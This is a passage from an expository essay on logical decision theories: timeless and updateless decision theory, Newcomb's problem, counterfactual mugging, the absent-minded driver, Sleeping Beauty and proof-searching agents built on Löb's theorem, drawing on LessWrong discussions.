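where C is the output of the computation that is evaluating this very formula. The only difference from CDT is that C = a stands where the physical act a stood.

The second step matters because an agent's genes and upbringing help determine which computation it runs. Once the agent knows which computation it runs, its genes and upbringing give no further information about the output, so it can set the output without changing its beliefs about them. The formula also has to refer to itself, which it can do with a technique from Kurt Gödel's work in logic. The agent avoids an endless loop by assuming a value for its own output instead of running itself to find out.

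### Newcomb's problem and imperfect predictors

Andy's computation compares two possible outputs, "take only box B" and "take both". If it returns "take only box B", the copy takes one box, so box B is full and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. If it returns "take both", the copy takes both, so box B is empty and Andy leaves with $1,000. The computation therefore returns "take only box B" in both Andy and the copy.

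Real predictors would rarely run an exact copy. Yudkowsky points out that a quick calculation can reliably give the result of a slow one, as when the young Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the predictor's shortcut provably returns the same answer as Andy's reasoning, one node can represent both. The predictor might also simulate Andy in a thousand rooms painted in slightly different colors and find that he takes one box in 999 of them. Andy has no reason to base his choice on the paint, so the prediction for the actual room should be very reliable.

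To model a predictor who is usually right but not always, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's output to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. At 99% accuracy, TDT and EDT give each option the same value, so a TDT agent takes one box.

### The chewing-gum case

TDT disagrees with EDT about chewing gum. No arrow leads from the agent's computation to the gene that causes throat abscesses, so setting the output to "chew" or "abstain" doesn't change the probability that the agent has the gene. The agent therefore chews, for the same reason a CDT agent does.

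Yudkowsky is not satisfied with this, because he wants to know how the gene could correlate with deliberate choices at all. If everyone who read the study were a causal decision theorist, everyone would chew, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore imagines a population in which people without the gene reason as EDT recommends and abstain. The gene makes its carriers reason differently, using computation X, and they chew. A man called Louie is unsure which group he belongs to.

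In this population, the gene affects which computation a person runs but not the output of either computation. If X returned "abstain" instead of "chew", its users would still carry the gene and their death rate would rise from 89% to 99%. If Louie runs X and thinks "if only I abstained, I would probably not have the gene", he is mistakenly imagining that X could return "abstain" for him and "chew" for every other carrier. That is like imagining that 678 × 987 has one value in Mongolia and another on Neptune. If X returned "abstain", the whole population would abstain, and abstaining would not be evidence about anyone's genes.

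Yudkowsky needed this difference between a predictor and a gene to justify both taking one box and chewing the gum. The prediction depends on the output of the agent's computation, but the gene does not, even when it helps determine which computation the agent has.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players who run the same computation on equivalent inputs must make the same choice, so a TDT agent facing its exact copy compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. Unlike Hofstadter's argument, TDT also gives an answer when the agent is unsure what kind of player it faces.

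Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. With probability q, the other player runs the same computation as the agent. Otherwise, the other player's choice has no connection with the agent's. The agent's expected payoffs are then:

| | Unrelated players defect | Unrelated players cooperate |
|---|---|---|
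| The agent cooperates | 3q | 3 |
| The agent defects | 1 | 5 − 4q |

If unrelated players defect, cooperating is better when 3q > 1, which means q > 1/3. If they cooperate, cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − 4q, which means q > 1/2. The threshold is higher in the second case because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector. A CDT agent defects for every value of q.

Yudkowsky concluded in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that agents in a small group of similar reasoners have a low q when they meet a stranger, so they might defect in marginal cases where members of a large group cooperate. An agent in a large group can't separate its choice from the others' by basing it on random noise, because they would have the same idea for the same reason. He called his understanding of these questions "still shaky".

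### Four arguments for the counterfactuals

CDT, EDT and TDT use the same utilities, so they can differ on what to do only if they assign different probabilities to the results of each act. Yudkowsky admits that no experiment can show which probabilities are right, including TDT's, because the theories differ about the options the agent turns down. If the agent's computation is deterministic, it is also logically impossible for it to return any output but one. The other options the agent considers are logical counterfactuals, suppositions that a fixed computation returns something it does not return. Yudkowsky gives four reasons for treating these counterfactuals as TDT does.

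A TDT agent can check its predictions by trying something different "just once for curiosity". If it normally takes one box, it correctly expects to get $1,000 from taking both. An EDT agent without the gene expects to face chewers' high death rate if it chews gum, but if it tried gum for a while, it would find that its own risk was low. A CDT agent can mispredict even the result of the act it chooses. If box B was full on 63 of the last 100 occasions, the agent may estimate a 63% chance that it is full now, while deciding to take both boxes. It would then accept a $100 side bet that returns $500 if box B is full, because it expects to gain $215 on average. But it loses the bet, because the predictor foresaw that it would take both boxes and left box B empty.

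A CDT agent can avoid that bet by predicting its own choice, though it must then revise its predictions whenever it tries something new. A defender of CDT can also propose a different experiment, which Yudkowsky himself describes. In it, an outside force that the predictor did not foresee presses the "one box" button for the agent, and the agent gets nothing, as CDT predicts. Trying one box out of curiosity shows what happens to agents whose reasoning leads them to take one box. CDT's defenders already agree that those agents get rich, so the curiosity experiment cannot show that their way of imagining the alternative is wrong.

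Yudkowsky also argues that a CDT agent imagines something it can see to be impossible. When it supposes that it takes one box and finds it empty, it is supposing that the same computation returned one answer in the simulation and another in the room. A TDT agent also imagines impossible things, since it considers outputs that it will not return, but it does not yet know which they are. This distinction holds when the predictor runs an exact simulation. It is weaker when the predictor is right 99% of the time by some other method, because that predictor can be wrong without contradiction. The distinction also depends on the TDT agent being unsure of its own decision, since an agent that could prove in advance what it would do would know which outputs were impossible.

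Yudkowsky's complaint about special treatment concerns Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches a thousand people play Newcomb's problem and correctly infers the contents of box B from each choice. For his own turn, Bob uses a different graph, in which his choice has no causes and no connection with the box. A TDT agent uses one graph for everybody. This inconsistency gives Bob a good reason to adopt the timeless diagram when he makes predictions. But he could adopt it and still perform surgery on his physical act instead of on the output node. As Yudkowsky says, using the diagrams does not commit anyone to TDT's decision procedure.

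The remaining argument, from results, is the main one. No observation can show how to imagine an impossible case, so Yudkowsky recommends imagining it in whichever way brings the agent the best outcomes. Two-boxers will dispute which outcomes count, for the same reasons they gave when asked why they were not rich.

Two-boxers may also insist that no choice can change what is already in the box. In a version by the science writer Martin Gardner, box B holds a large number, and the agent gets the million if the number is prime. Nobody can make a composite number prime by choosing. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either. An egg changes if it is whole at 7:00 and broken at 8:00, but a decision, like a number, only ever has one value. He prefers to say that a decision determines an outcome, even one that is already fixed, and in this sense the theory is timeless.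 This wording avoids the apparent absurdity of changing something fixed, but a two-boxer can accept it and still deny that this kind of determination should guide a choice.

### What was missing

The paper does not specify TDT fully enough for a programmer to build an agent that uses it. Where the decision procedure should appear, Yudkowsky writes, "I delay the formal presentation of a timeless decision algorithm". He wanted to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which requires that an option still look best when the agent supposes it has chosen that option. The rest of the paper discusses choice and determinism and does not return to the algorithm.

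He also gives no method for assigning probabilities to the results of computations, and says that "ask a human mathematician" will do for the moment. In the calculator example, a trustworthy source narrowed the answer to two numbers. An agent without such help would need its own way to judge how likely each output was.

The harder gap to fill is how to draw the graph. Andy's diagram is easy to draw because the story says the experimenters copied him. A real machine would have to work out for itself which other processes run its computation, or something close enough to count, and the paper has no rule for this. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists this kind of problem among the theory's "visible incompletenesses", including computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without simulating them. It claims that TDT solves 95% of the Newcomblike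 problems Yudkowsky had seen in the literature, provided someone sets up the graph correctly. But whoever draws an arrow from the agent's output to box B has already settled that the agent should take one box, so much of the solution lies in setting up the graph.

Yudkowsky acknowledged TDT's limits. He called his treatment of imperfect predictors "somewhat ad-hoc" and thought causal graphs were poorly suited to mathematical proof, where knowing A can settle everything that follows from A. He also argued that CDT's defenders had done no better, since they did not explain where their counterfactual probabilities came from. TDT at least used Pearl's graphs and ordinary logic to supply part of the structure behind such probabilities. He knew that the theory still did not solve some problems, including counterfactual mugging.

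Readers had trouble judging the theory while so little of it was in print. *Ingredients* opens with Dai asking why Yudkowsky had not said earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, since this would have saved people a lot of guessing. A critic on the forum called the theory vaporware. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who knew the literature could reconstruct it from his list of ingredients, and that adding Greek letters would only make it look more finished than it was. One reader answered that the list had given him ideas for his own research but not enough detail to look for flaws. He added that anyone who tried to rebuild the theory and got stuck could not tell whether the fault was theirs or Yudkowsky's. The 2010 paper partly addressed this complaint by making the diagrams clear enough to criticize, but it left readers to supply the algorithm.

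### A predictor that simulates TDT

The 2012 LessWrong post *Problematic Problems for TDT* described two cases in which TDT agents do worse than CDT agents. Both involve Omega, the forum's usual name for a truthful and very powerful predictor.

In one case, Omega offers the two boxes of Newcomb's problem, but instead of predicting the player's choice, it has already simulated an agent running TDT on the same problem. It tells the player this, and says that it filled box B if the simulated agent took one box and left it empty otherwise. A TDT player reasons that its choice and the simulated agent's are the same output, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player works out that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000. If Omega raises the sum in box A to nearly $1,000,000, the CDT player gets almost twice as much as the TDT player.

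The other case has ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the player may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie. The TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance. Anyone else can work out that the money is in box 1 and take it.

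The post's author argued that these problems are as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends on which boxes the player takes and not on how the player decides. One commenter disagreed, arguing that naming a theory in the problem covertly discriminates against it. This commenter imagined "TDT-prime", a program identical to TDT except for a trivial difference that shows it is not the simulated agent. TDT-prime would take both boxes and get the extra thousand. Another commenter noted that every player except the TDT agent knows it is not in the simulation, so the players do not face the same problem.

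The replies explain why the TDT agent loses, but they do not answer the objection to Yudkowsky's general claim. In the two-box case, Omega runs the same simulation whoever is playing, so the problem appears to meet his definition of a decision-determined problem. Yet a CDT agent beats the TDT agent, which the definition was supposed to rule out. One commenter agreed that the case was fair by Yudkowsky's definition but said it still worked like an unfair test.

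Others tried to change TDT so that each program could tell itself apart from the simulated one. Suppose Alice and Bob are identical TDT programs except for a code comment giving the program's name, and Omega simulates Alice. Bob detects the difference and takes both boxes, while Alice has to take one. But programs that distinguish themselves this finely might also fail to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defender of the idea replied that the two games differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice looks at Bob while Bob looks at Alice, so their situations match and they should cooperate. In Omega's game, the simulated Alice looks at another Alice, so Bob is not in her position. Even if this works, Omega can always simulate the exact version that is playing, so every version does worse than CDT on some problem of this kind.

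A further variant removes the obvious bias against TDT. Omega flips a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both, so box B is full half the time. The TDT player averages $500,000 and the CDT player $501,000 (the commenter who described the variant gave $500,500, apparently a slip). But if TDT also recommended taking both boxes, box B would always be empty and both players would get $1,000. As another commenter observed, a theory's followers earn about half a million dollars more if it recommends taking one box than if it recommends taking both, whatever the other theory recommends.

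A TDT agent's choice can therefore be the best one open to it even when another agent has better options. The post also asked whether a TDT agent that expected such problems would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. In the original two-box case, it would gain $1,000 by doing so in advance, provided that Omega still simulated an unmodified TDT agent. Yudkowsky had wanted a theory that gave agents no reason to change themselves in this way. How much this exception matters depends on how often a machine would meet a predictor that modeled its particular decision theory and rewarded agents that used other theories. The commenters thought such tests were easy to invent, but one was not sure that any existed in the real world.

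## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy before the evidence

An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) does whatever looked best according to the probabilities it had before it observed anything. TDT changed how an agent imagines its alternatives, but a TDT agent still revises its beliefs on new evidence and chooses by them. Nesov had already posed a problem in which choosing by revised beliefs looks like a mistake.

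### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Nesov imagines that Omega, the truthful predictor, tells someone it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks them for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given them $10,000, but only if it had predicted that they would pay the $100 after tails. Paying has no other consequence, and Omega will never come back.

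Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

- pay after tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- refuse after tails: $0

After the toss, a person who pays is simply $100 poorer. Someone who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but Nesov's player learns of the deal and the result at the same moment. Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so the player can't assume that a counterpart somewhere is collecting the money. (A commenter later noticed that Von Korff, the subject of Easwaran's 2007 blog post, had already invented much the same case.)

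CDT and EDT agents both refuse because, once they know the coin landed tails, they assign zero probability to winning the $10,000 whatever they do. A TDT agent has the same difficulty. It imagines setting the output of its computation, which also sets the output of Omega's simulation, but the simulation affects the payoff only if the coin landed heads. The agent has already ruled that out, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined, which is reasonable for a theory without a finished algorithm. According to the page, Yudkowsky favored paying if Omega keeps repeating the offer, since paying improves the player's chances in the next round.

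The older theories' advice also depends on when the agent decides. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a CDT agent would commit to paying if it could do so before Omega scanned it, but after the scan it would refuse, even with the coin still in the air. An EDT agent would commit at any time until it learned the result.

After Yudkowsky summarized TDT, Nesov commented that he did not want to become a TDT agent. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays, just as a CDT agent has a reason to rewrite itself before Newcomb's problem. TDT therefore fails the test of reflective consistency that Yudkowsky had used against CDT.

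### Dai's algorithm

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves out the step in which the agent revises its beliefs. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which can read its own source code. S receives an input X, a bit string containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y.

S chooses an output by considering what would follow if it returned Y on input X instead of some other string. Any program that calls S with that input would receive Y. The choice also affects programs that call a different subroutine, if that subroutine always returns the same output as S or the first bit of S's output. Dai calls these effects the logical consequences of the choice. He treats the physical universe as a program that contains S, so an agent's preferences about the universe become preferences about how that program runs.

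Since S does not know which program its universe is, Dai gives it three things:

- a list of world programs P₁, P₂, and so on, that the agent cares about
- a utility function over their execution histories, which record everything that happens when the programs run
- a "mathematical intuition" module, which estimates how likely each set of histories is, supposing that S returns Y on input X

A short formal note from 2011 by McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, turns this into a formula. If E is a sequence of histories, one for each program, and M is the module's estimate, the agent returns the Y that maximizes

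EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

The agent uses the input X to identify which call to S it is answering, but not to change the weight it gives to any world program.

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program. (He swapped heads and tails, but Nesov's version is easier to follow here.) The AI starts with $100. In the tails run, the program calls S with the input "tails" and takes the $100 if S returns "give $100". In the heads run, it calls Omega's prediction of what S returns on "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

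| S returns on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Even if Omega's predictions are far from perfect, S should pay as long as paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point, because the average gain from the prediction then exceeds the average cost of $50.

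Dai acknowledged that nobody knew how to write the mathematical intuition module. He listed logical uncertainty as an open problem, along with the translation of human preferences into preferences about programs, and called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder. A forum critic added that the answer can depend on how someone writes the world program. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if the program calls S both in the room and in the predictor, but may take both boxes if the predictor instead calls a separate subroutine that happens to match S. TDT's answer may likewise depend on how someone draws the arrows in its graphs.

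### How an updateless agent learns

Dai used an urn of five red balls and five white ones to answer the worry that an agent that never revises a probability cannot learn. The AI watches someone draw the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. The world program calls S before each draw with the list of colors drawn so far, and the AI gives equal weight to all 10! possible orders of the balls.

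Suppose the first two balls are red. S's answer to the input "red, red" affects the score only in orders that begin with two reds. In all other orders, the program never calls S with that input, so they add the same amount to the average whatever S returns. Three balls in eight are now red, so if S answers q, its average score on this draw is

(3/8) log q + (5/8) log(1 − q)

This is highest when q = 3/8. A Bayesian who updated on the two red balls would give the same answer. In Dai's sample run, S gives 0.5 at first, 0.444 after one red ball, 0.375 after two, and 0 once the red balls have run out.

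Updating and UDT therefore agree whenever an answer affects only the worlds in which the agent receives that input. They can disagree in counterfactual mugging because the answer to "tails" also determines what happens if the coin lands heads. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2010) told a reader that a UDT agent does not notice that it is in the tails world, and sees two worlds with fixed weights and a choice that affects both.

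### Two numbered copies

In February 2010, Dai found a problem that his algorithm could not reliably solve. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

The copy with the number 1 has to estimate what its choice implies about the other copy's choice. If choosing A means the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B means the other chooses B, and the copy expects nothing either way. If choosing A means the other chooses B, both options are worth $10 and the copy may as well pick A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

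Dai's repair was to choose a policy before looking at the input. There are four:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | A | B | $10 |
| 3 | B | A | $10 |
| 4 | B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best. Because both copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way, say in favor of policy 2. Each then looks up its own number and acts on the policy. Dai called the corrected theory UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the policy f that maximizes

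EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and returns f(X) when it receives input X. The module now estimates what would happen if the agent followed the whole policy f, not what would happen if it gave one output to one input.

McAllister objected that UDT1 was not really broken. A programmer could give it an intuition module that expects copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B, and both copies would then choose correctly. A critic called this cheating, because the programmer would have solved the problem and hidden the solution in the module. McAllister is right that UDT1's definition permits such a module, but UDT1.1 finds the answer without the programmer supplying it.

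*Updateless Decision Theory* gives a second example. Someone flips a coin, shows an agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate the agent seeing the other face, and pay nothing if the simulation chooses differently. A UDT1 agent that expects the simulation to take $10 may take $10 too. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it always takes the $20.

The repair requires comparing 2ⁿ policies when there are two possible outputs and n possible inputs, so ten inputs give 1,024. Dai acknowledged that it works only for agents with the same code and preferences. If Omega labels the players with a spade and a club, players running different programs may order the suits differently and so break the tie differently.

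Choosing a policy also affects whether an agent carries out its threats. In an example from the same reference page, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under standard game theory, she should let it go, because revenge would now only leave her worse off. Under UDT, she carries out the threat if being known to do so deters enough theft that she rarely has to take revenge.

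### The absent-minded driver

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a problem that has a similar conflict between plans and later choices but no predictor. Dai brought it to the forum in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). A driver will pass two exits that look the same, X and then Y, and can't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. He gets 0 for leaving at X, 4 for leaving at Y, and 1 for driving past both. Yudkowsky points out in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* that the two decisions match only because the driver's memory is poor.

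Before setting out, the driver can choose a probability p of continuing at each exit. His expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

At an exit, he may try to take account of where he is. If he thinks he is at X with probability α, his expected payoff becomes

α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)]

One commenter reasoned that α should be 1/(1 + p), because the driver reaches Y on a fraction p of his trips. The payoff formula then simplifies to (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. But a driver who uses 0.53 averages only about 1.28 per trip, less than he would have got by keeping to the plan. The commenter's explanation was that the formula counts trips past both exits twice, once at each decision, although each trip has only one payoff. The formula gives the right odds for a bet offered at every exit, but the driver should not choose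 p to maximize it.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry proposed a different solution, which they called action-optimality. At each exit, the driver chooses the best action while holding fixed what he does at the other exit. The plan of continuing with probability 2/3 passes this test. But if the driver can't randomize, no plan passes, not even the best one available, which is to continue both times. A driver who always continues is equally likely to be at X or Y when he sees an exit, so leaving would give him 2 on average instead of 1. A driver who always leaves must be at X, and he would get 4 by continuing once and leaving at Y.

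Under UDT, the driver should follow the plan. In Dai's version, S receives a random string at each exit and returns "exit" for one third of the possible strings. Dai conceded that the driver never calculates the probability of being at X, though many people feel he should, and said this may be why the economists looked for other solutions.

The disagreement has continued. Milano and Perea write that most papers find a conflict between the best plan and the best choice at an exit, and they offer two ways to resolve it. In one, a driver who sees an exit should continue with a probability of about 0.53. They argue that only their solution protects him from a series of bets that is certain to lose him money. This argument is stronger for bets at each exit than for the trip itself, where continuing with a probability of 2/3 still gives a higher average payoff.

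### Sleeping Beauty without probabilities

Sleeping Beauty is a related puzzle in philosophy. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. "Halfers" say she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

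Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that Beauty can decide what to do without settling this. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What she should pay depends on how she values money that her other awakening receives:

| What Beauty values | Expected gain at price x | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
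| The total gained at all her awakenings | 1 − (3/2)x | £2/3 |
| The average gained per awakening | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

In both rows, each side of the coin has a probability of 1/2, as it did on Sunday. Beauty's gains after tails count twice in the total because she buys two coupons. The price she pays reflects her values and her decision theory rather than her beliefs, even though a Beauty who pays £2/3 looks like a thirder and one who pays £1/2 looks like a halfer. Armstrong notes that a halfer who follows EDT generally acts like a thirder who follows CDT.

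The argument assumes that Beauty can, on Sunday, commit her later selves to a choice. In another version, there is no Sunday Beauty, and someone creates one copy or two depending on a coin flip. Armstrong then also needs the principle that a problem's history makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. If the copies care only about themselves, he needs another principle, that two problems should be treated alike if they have the same possible joint decisions and payoffs.

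He extends the method to non-identical agents using what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents might make. It is self-confirming if the agents make it true when they both believe it. For twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, "we will both choose the same" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts such a linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

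Armstrong describes this theory as the anthropic version of UDT. He does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory, and he sets aside the question of how non-identical agents should divide the gains from cooperation. Dai's repair of the numbered-copies problem also left that question unsolved.

### Should the player pay after tails?

Most people who object to UDT object to paying Omega. When a reader of Nesov's post asked why anyone should pay, a commenter replied by imagining that the coin had landed heads. In that case, Omega says it would have paid $10,000, but its simulation of the player refused to give $100. The player would then wish to have been the sort of person who pays. The commenter concluded that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y should do X when Y happens.

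The reply was that this was not Nesov's situation, because the coin has already landed. The two results are no longer equally likely, and paying does not make the $10,000 any more likely. Imagining heads does give a good argument for wanting the disposition before the toss. But two-boxers deny that this makes it rational to pay, because they can wish for a disposition that would make them rich and still think it irrational to act on it.

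Another commenter proposed a more ordinary case. Only two tickets are left in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and your friend Bob, knowing you are away, buys one for you for $100. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Several people thought they would owe it to him. But Bob is a friend who might do them another favor, and he might have given them the winnings even if he expected no repayment. These differences could explain why they felt obliged.

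A symmetric version of the mugging gives a clearer argument. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the player would have paid after the other result. An agent that ignores the other result refuses and gets nothing, while an agent that takes it into account pays and gains $9,900. A critic replied that an agent could update on the coin and still pay if it expected to make the same choice either way. A further version answers this objection by asking for $200 after tails, so that the two choices need not match. Paying then gains $9,900 after heads or $9,800 after tails. These cases show that ignoring what one would have done can mean forgoing a certain gain. They differ from Nesov's version, in which a player who pays after tails loses money.

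Others would pay because they might be the simulation. If Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the player, and the copy can't tell that it is a copy, paying might earn the real player $10,000. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents who reason this way can also pay, but their decision depends on how many copies Omega runs. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after one result and pays only $100 after the other, which makes paying worth −$0.50 in advance. If Omega runs two simulations to decide whether to pay the $100, a player may reason that there is a two-thirds chance of being one of them. Paying then seems worth (2/3) × $100 − (1/3) × $101, or about $33. The player accepts a losing deal by counting the $100 payment twice, as the absent-minded driver did.

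A recent reading of UDT concedes more to its critics. It holds that the updateless agent is keeping a commitment to its past self, and that whether paying is rational at that moment is a separate question. Everyone agrees that a person who can bind themselves before the toss should do so. Since nobody can foresee every such deal, a person can make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. After tails, they pay for the same reason people keep other resolutions that have become unpleasant. A CDT agent can accept this, because making the commitment now has good effects. Such an agent's successor would still ignore predictors who had scanned it before the commitment, but the reading's defenders think this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted human choices that accurately.

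This explains why someone might pay without believing in other worlds or thinking they can change the past. But it gives them no reason to pay if they had made no such commitment when the coin landed. UDT applies in that case too, and to Armstrong's newly created copies, who have no past self that could have made a commitment. The commitment reading is therefore a better argument for building an updateless machine, or for becoming updateless in advance, than for the claim that Nesov's player ought to pay.

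### Whose prior?

In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong member asked in July 2009 where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. Heads and tails are still equally likely for someone who only hears about the problem, but for the player, 0.5 is the probability from an earlier time, so UDT has to specify which time's probability to use.

A comment under Dai's post suggested the time of construction. Upon receiving X, the agent would work out which output its creator would have listed for X in a complete table of answers, given enough time and computing power. A reader named this "pass the buck" decision theory. Under this rule, the agent would pay Omega if its creator didn't yet know how the coin would land, but would refuse if its creator built it after learning that the coin had landed tails.

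The prior can reverse the decision even when nobody has seen the coin. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is worthwhile only if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101, or about 1%, so an agent whose prior is 1 in 1,000 refuses. If that prior is mistaken, evidence that the coin is fair may not correct the decision, because a UDT agent does not use evidence to change how much weight it gives each world. A bad prior does less harm when the agent's choices affect only the worlds in which it sees the same evidence, as in the urn example.

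An early commenter invented a being called No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and asks them for nothing. An agent that updates can dismiss No-mega once Omega appears, but a UDT agent must still give weight to worlds where it meets No-mega. Suppose it meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise plays Nesov's game. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Others replied that No-mega was no more likely than another being who rewarded people for paying, so the two might cancel out. That is also a claim about the prior, and Dai's theory does not determine whether it is true.

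Dai's algorithm can take any list of worlds and any weights. Many on the forum assumed a universal prior, which gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs can produce. cousin_it told Nesov that the universal prior was not part of UDT proper. Nesov thought it was wrong for most preferences, including human ones. He had also said that choosing the best strategy in advance achieves reflective consistency "pretty much by definition". An agent with a poor prior can have that consistency too, because by its own prior it expects no gain from changing.

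The prior also has to include beliefs about mathematics. Dai later pointed out that although UDT1.1 doesn't update on coin flips, it still updates on what it proves, so it can go wrong when Omega uses an unknown digit of pi instead of a coin.

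## Agents that decide by searching for proofs

Dai's algorithm relied on a "mathematical intuition" module that nobody knew how to write. In August 2010, Slepnev replaced the module with a search for formal proofs about what follows from each action. His agent works only in worlds without chance, and its search is far too slow to be practical. But the agent is fully specified, so readers could prove theorems about how it behaves. They found that an agent of this kind can take $5 instead of $10 because of a valid proof.

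### Formal systems and Löb's theorem

A formal system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Most of the work described here uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also describe computer programs, because numbers can encode a program and every step of its run.

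A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, but a consistent system may still prove something false.

"P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, "P → Q" is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuously true. For the same reason, a system that proves "not P" also proves "P → Q" for every Q.

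The sign □P means "the system proves P". Since one can encode proofs as numbers, □P is itself a sentence about numbers, and PA can reason about it using three rules:

- If PA proves P, it also proves □P.
- PA proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q.
- PA proves □P → □□P.

The sentence □P → P means that P is true if PA proves it. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if a system proves □P → P, it also proves P. PA therefore proves □P → P only for the sentences P that it already proves.

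To prove the theorem, assume that the system proves □P → P. Gödel's technique for self-reference supplies a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L → P. The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □L. Then □□L, by the last of the three rules.
2. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, □L also gives □(□L → P). Together with □□L, this gives □P.
3. By assumption, □P implies P, so P.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove □L → P, which is equivalent to L. The system has now proved L.
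5. It therefore also proves □L, and □L → P then gives P.

In *An Introduction to Loeb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, LaVictoire (2015) uses the theorem to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let P be "2 + 2 = 5". Because P is false, □P → P means that the system does not prove P. A system that proved its own consistency would prove □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced LaVictoire's paper, the Institute's researchers cite Löb so often because his theorem shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the world.

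Löb's theorem is easy to misuse because it applies only to implications that the system proves. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky's popular introduction, sets a puzzle in which the theorem seems to show that 2 = 1 because nobody can prove that 2 = 1. If PA does not prove that 2 = 1, then □(2 = 1) → 2 = 1 is true, but PA can't prove this implication, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### An agent inside its world

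In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev imagines a deterministic program, world(), that returns the utility of the outcome. It contains a smaller deterministic program, agent(), that returns an action. The agent has the source code of both programs, so it has all the facts. In Newcomb's problem, agent() returns 1 to take only box B or 2 to take both boxes. world() calls agent() twice, once to fill box B and once to work out the payoff.

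The agent checks every proof up to some fixed length and collects the theorems of the form

agent() = A → world() = U

It then finds the theorem with the largest U and returns the A that goes with it.

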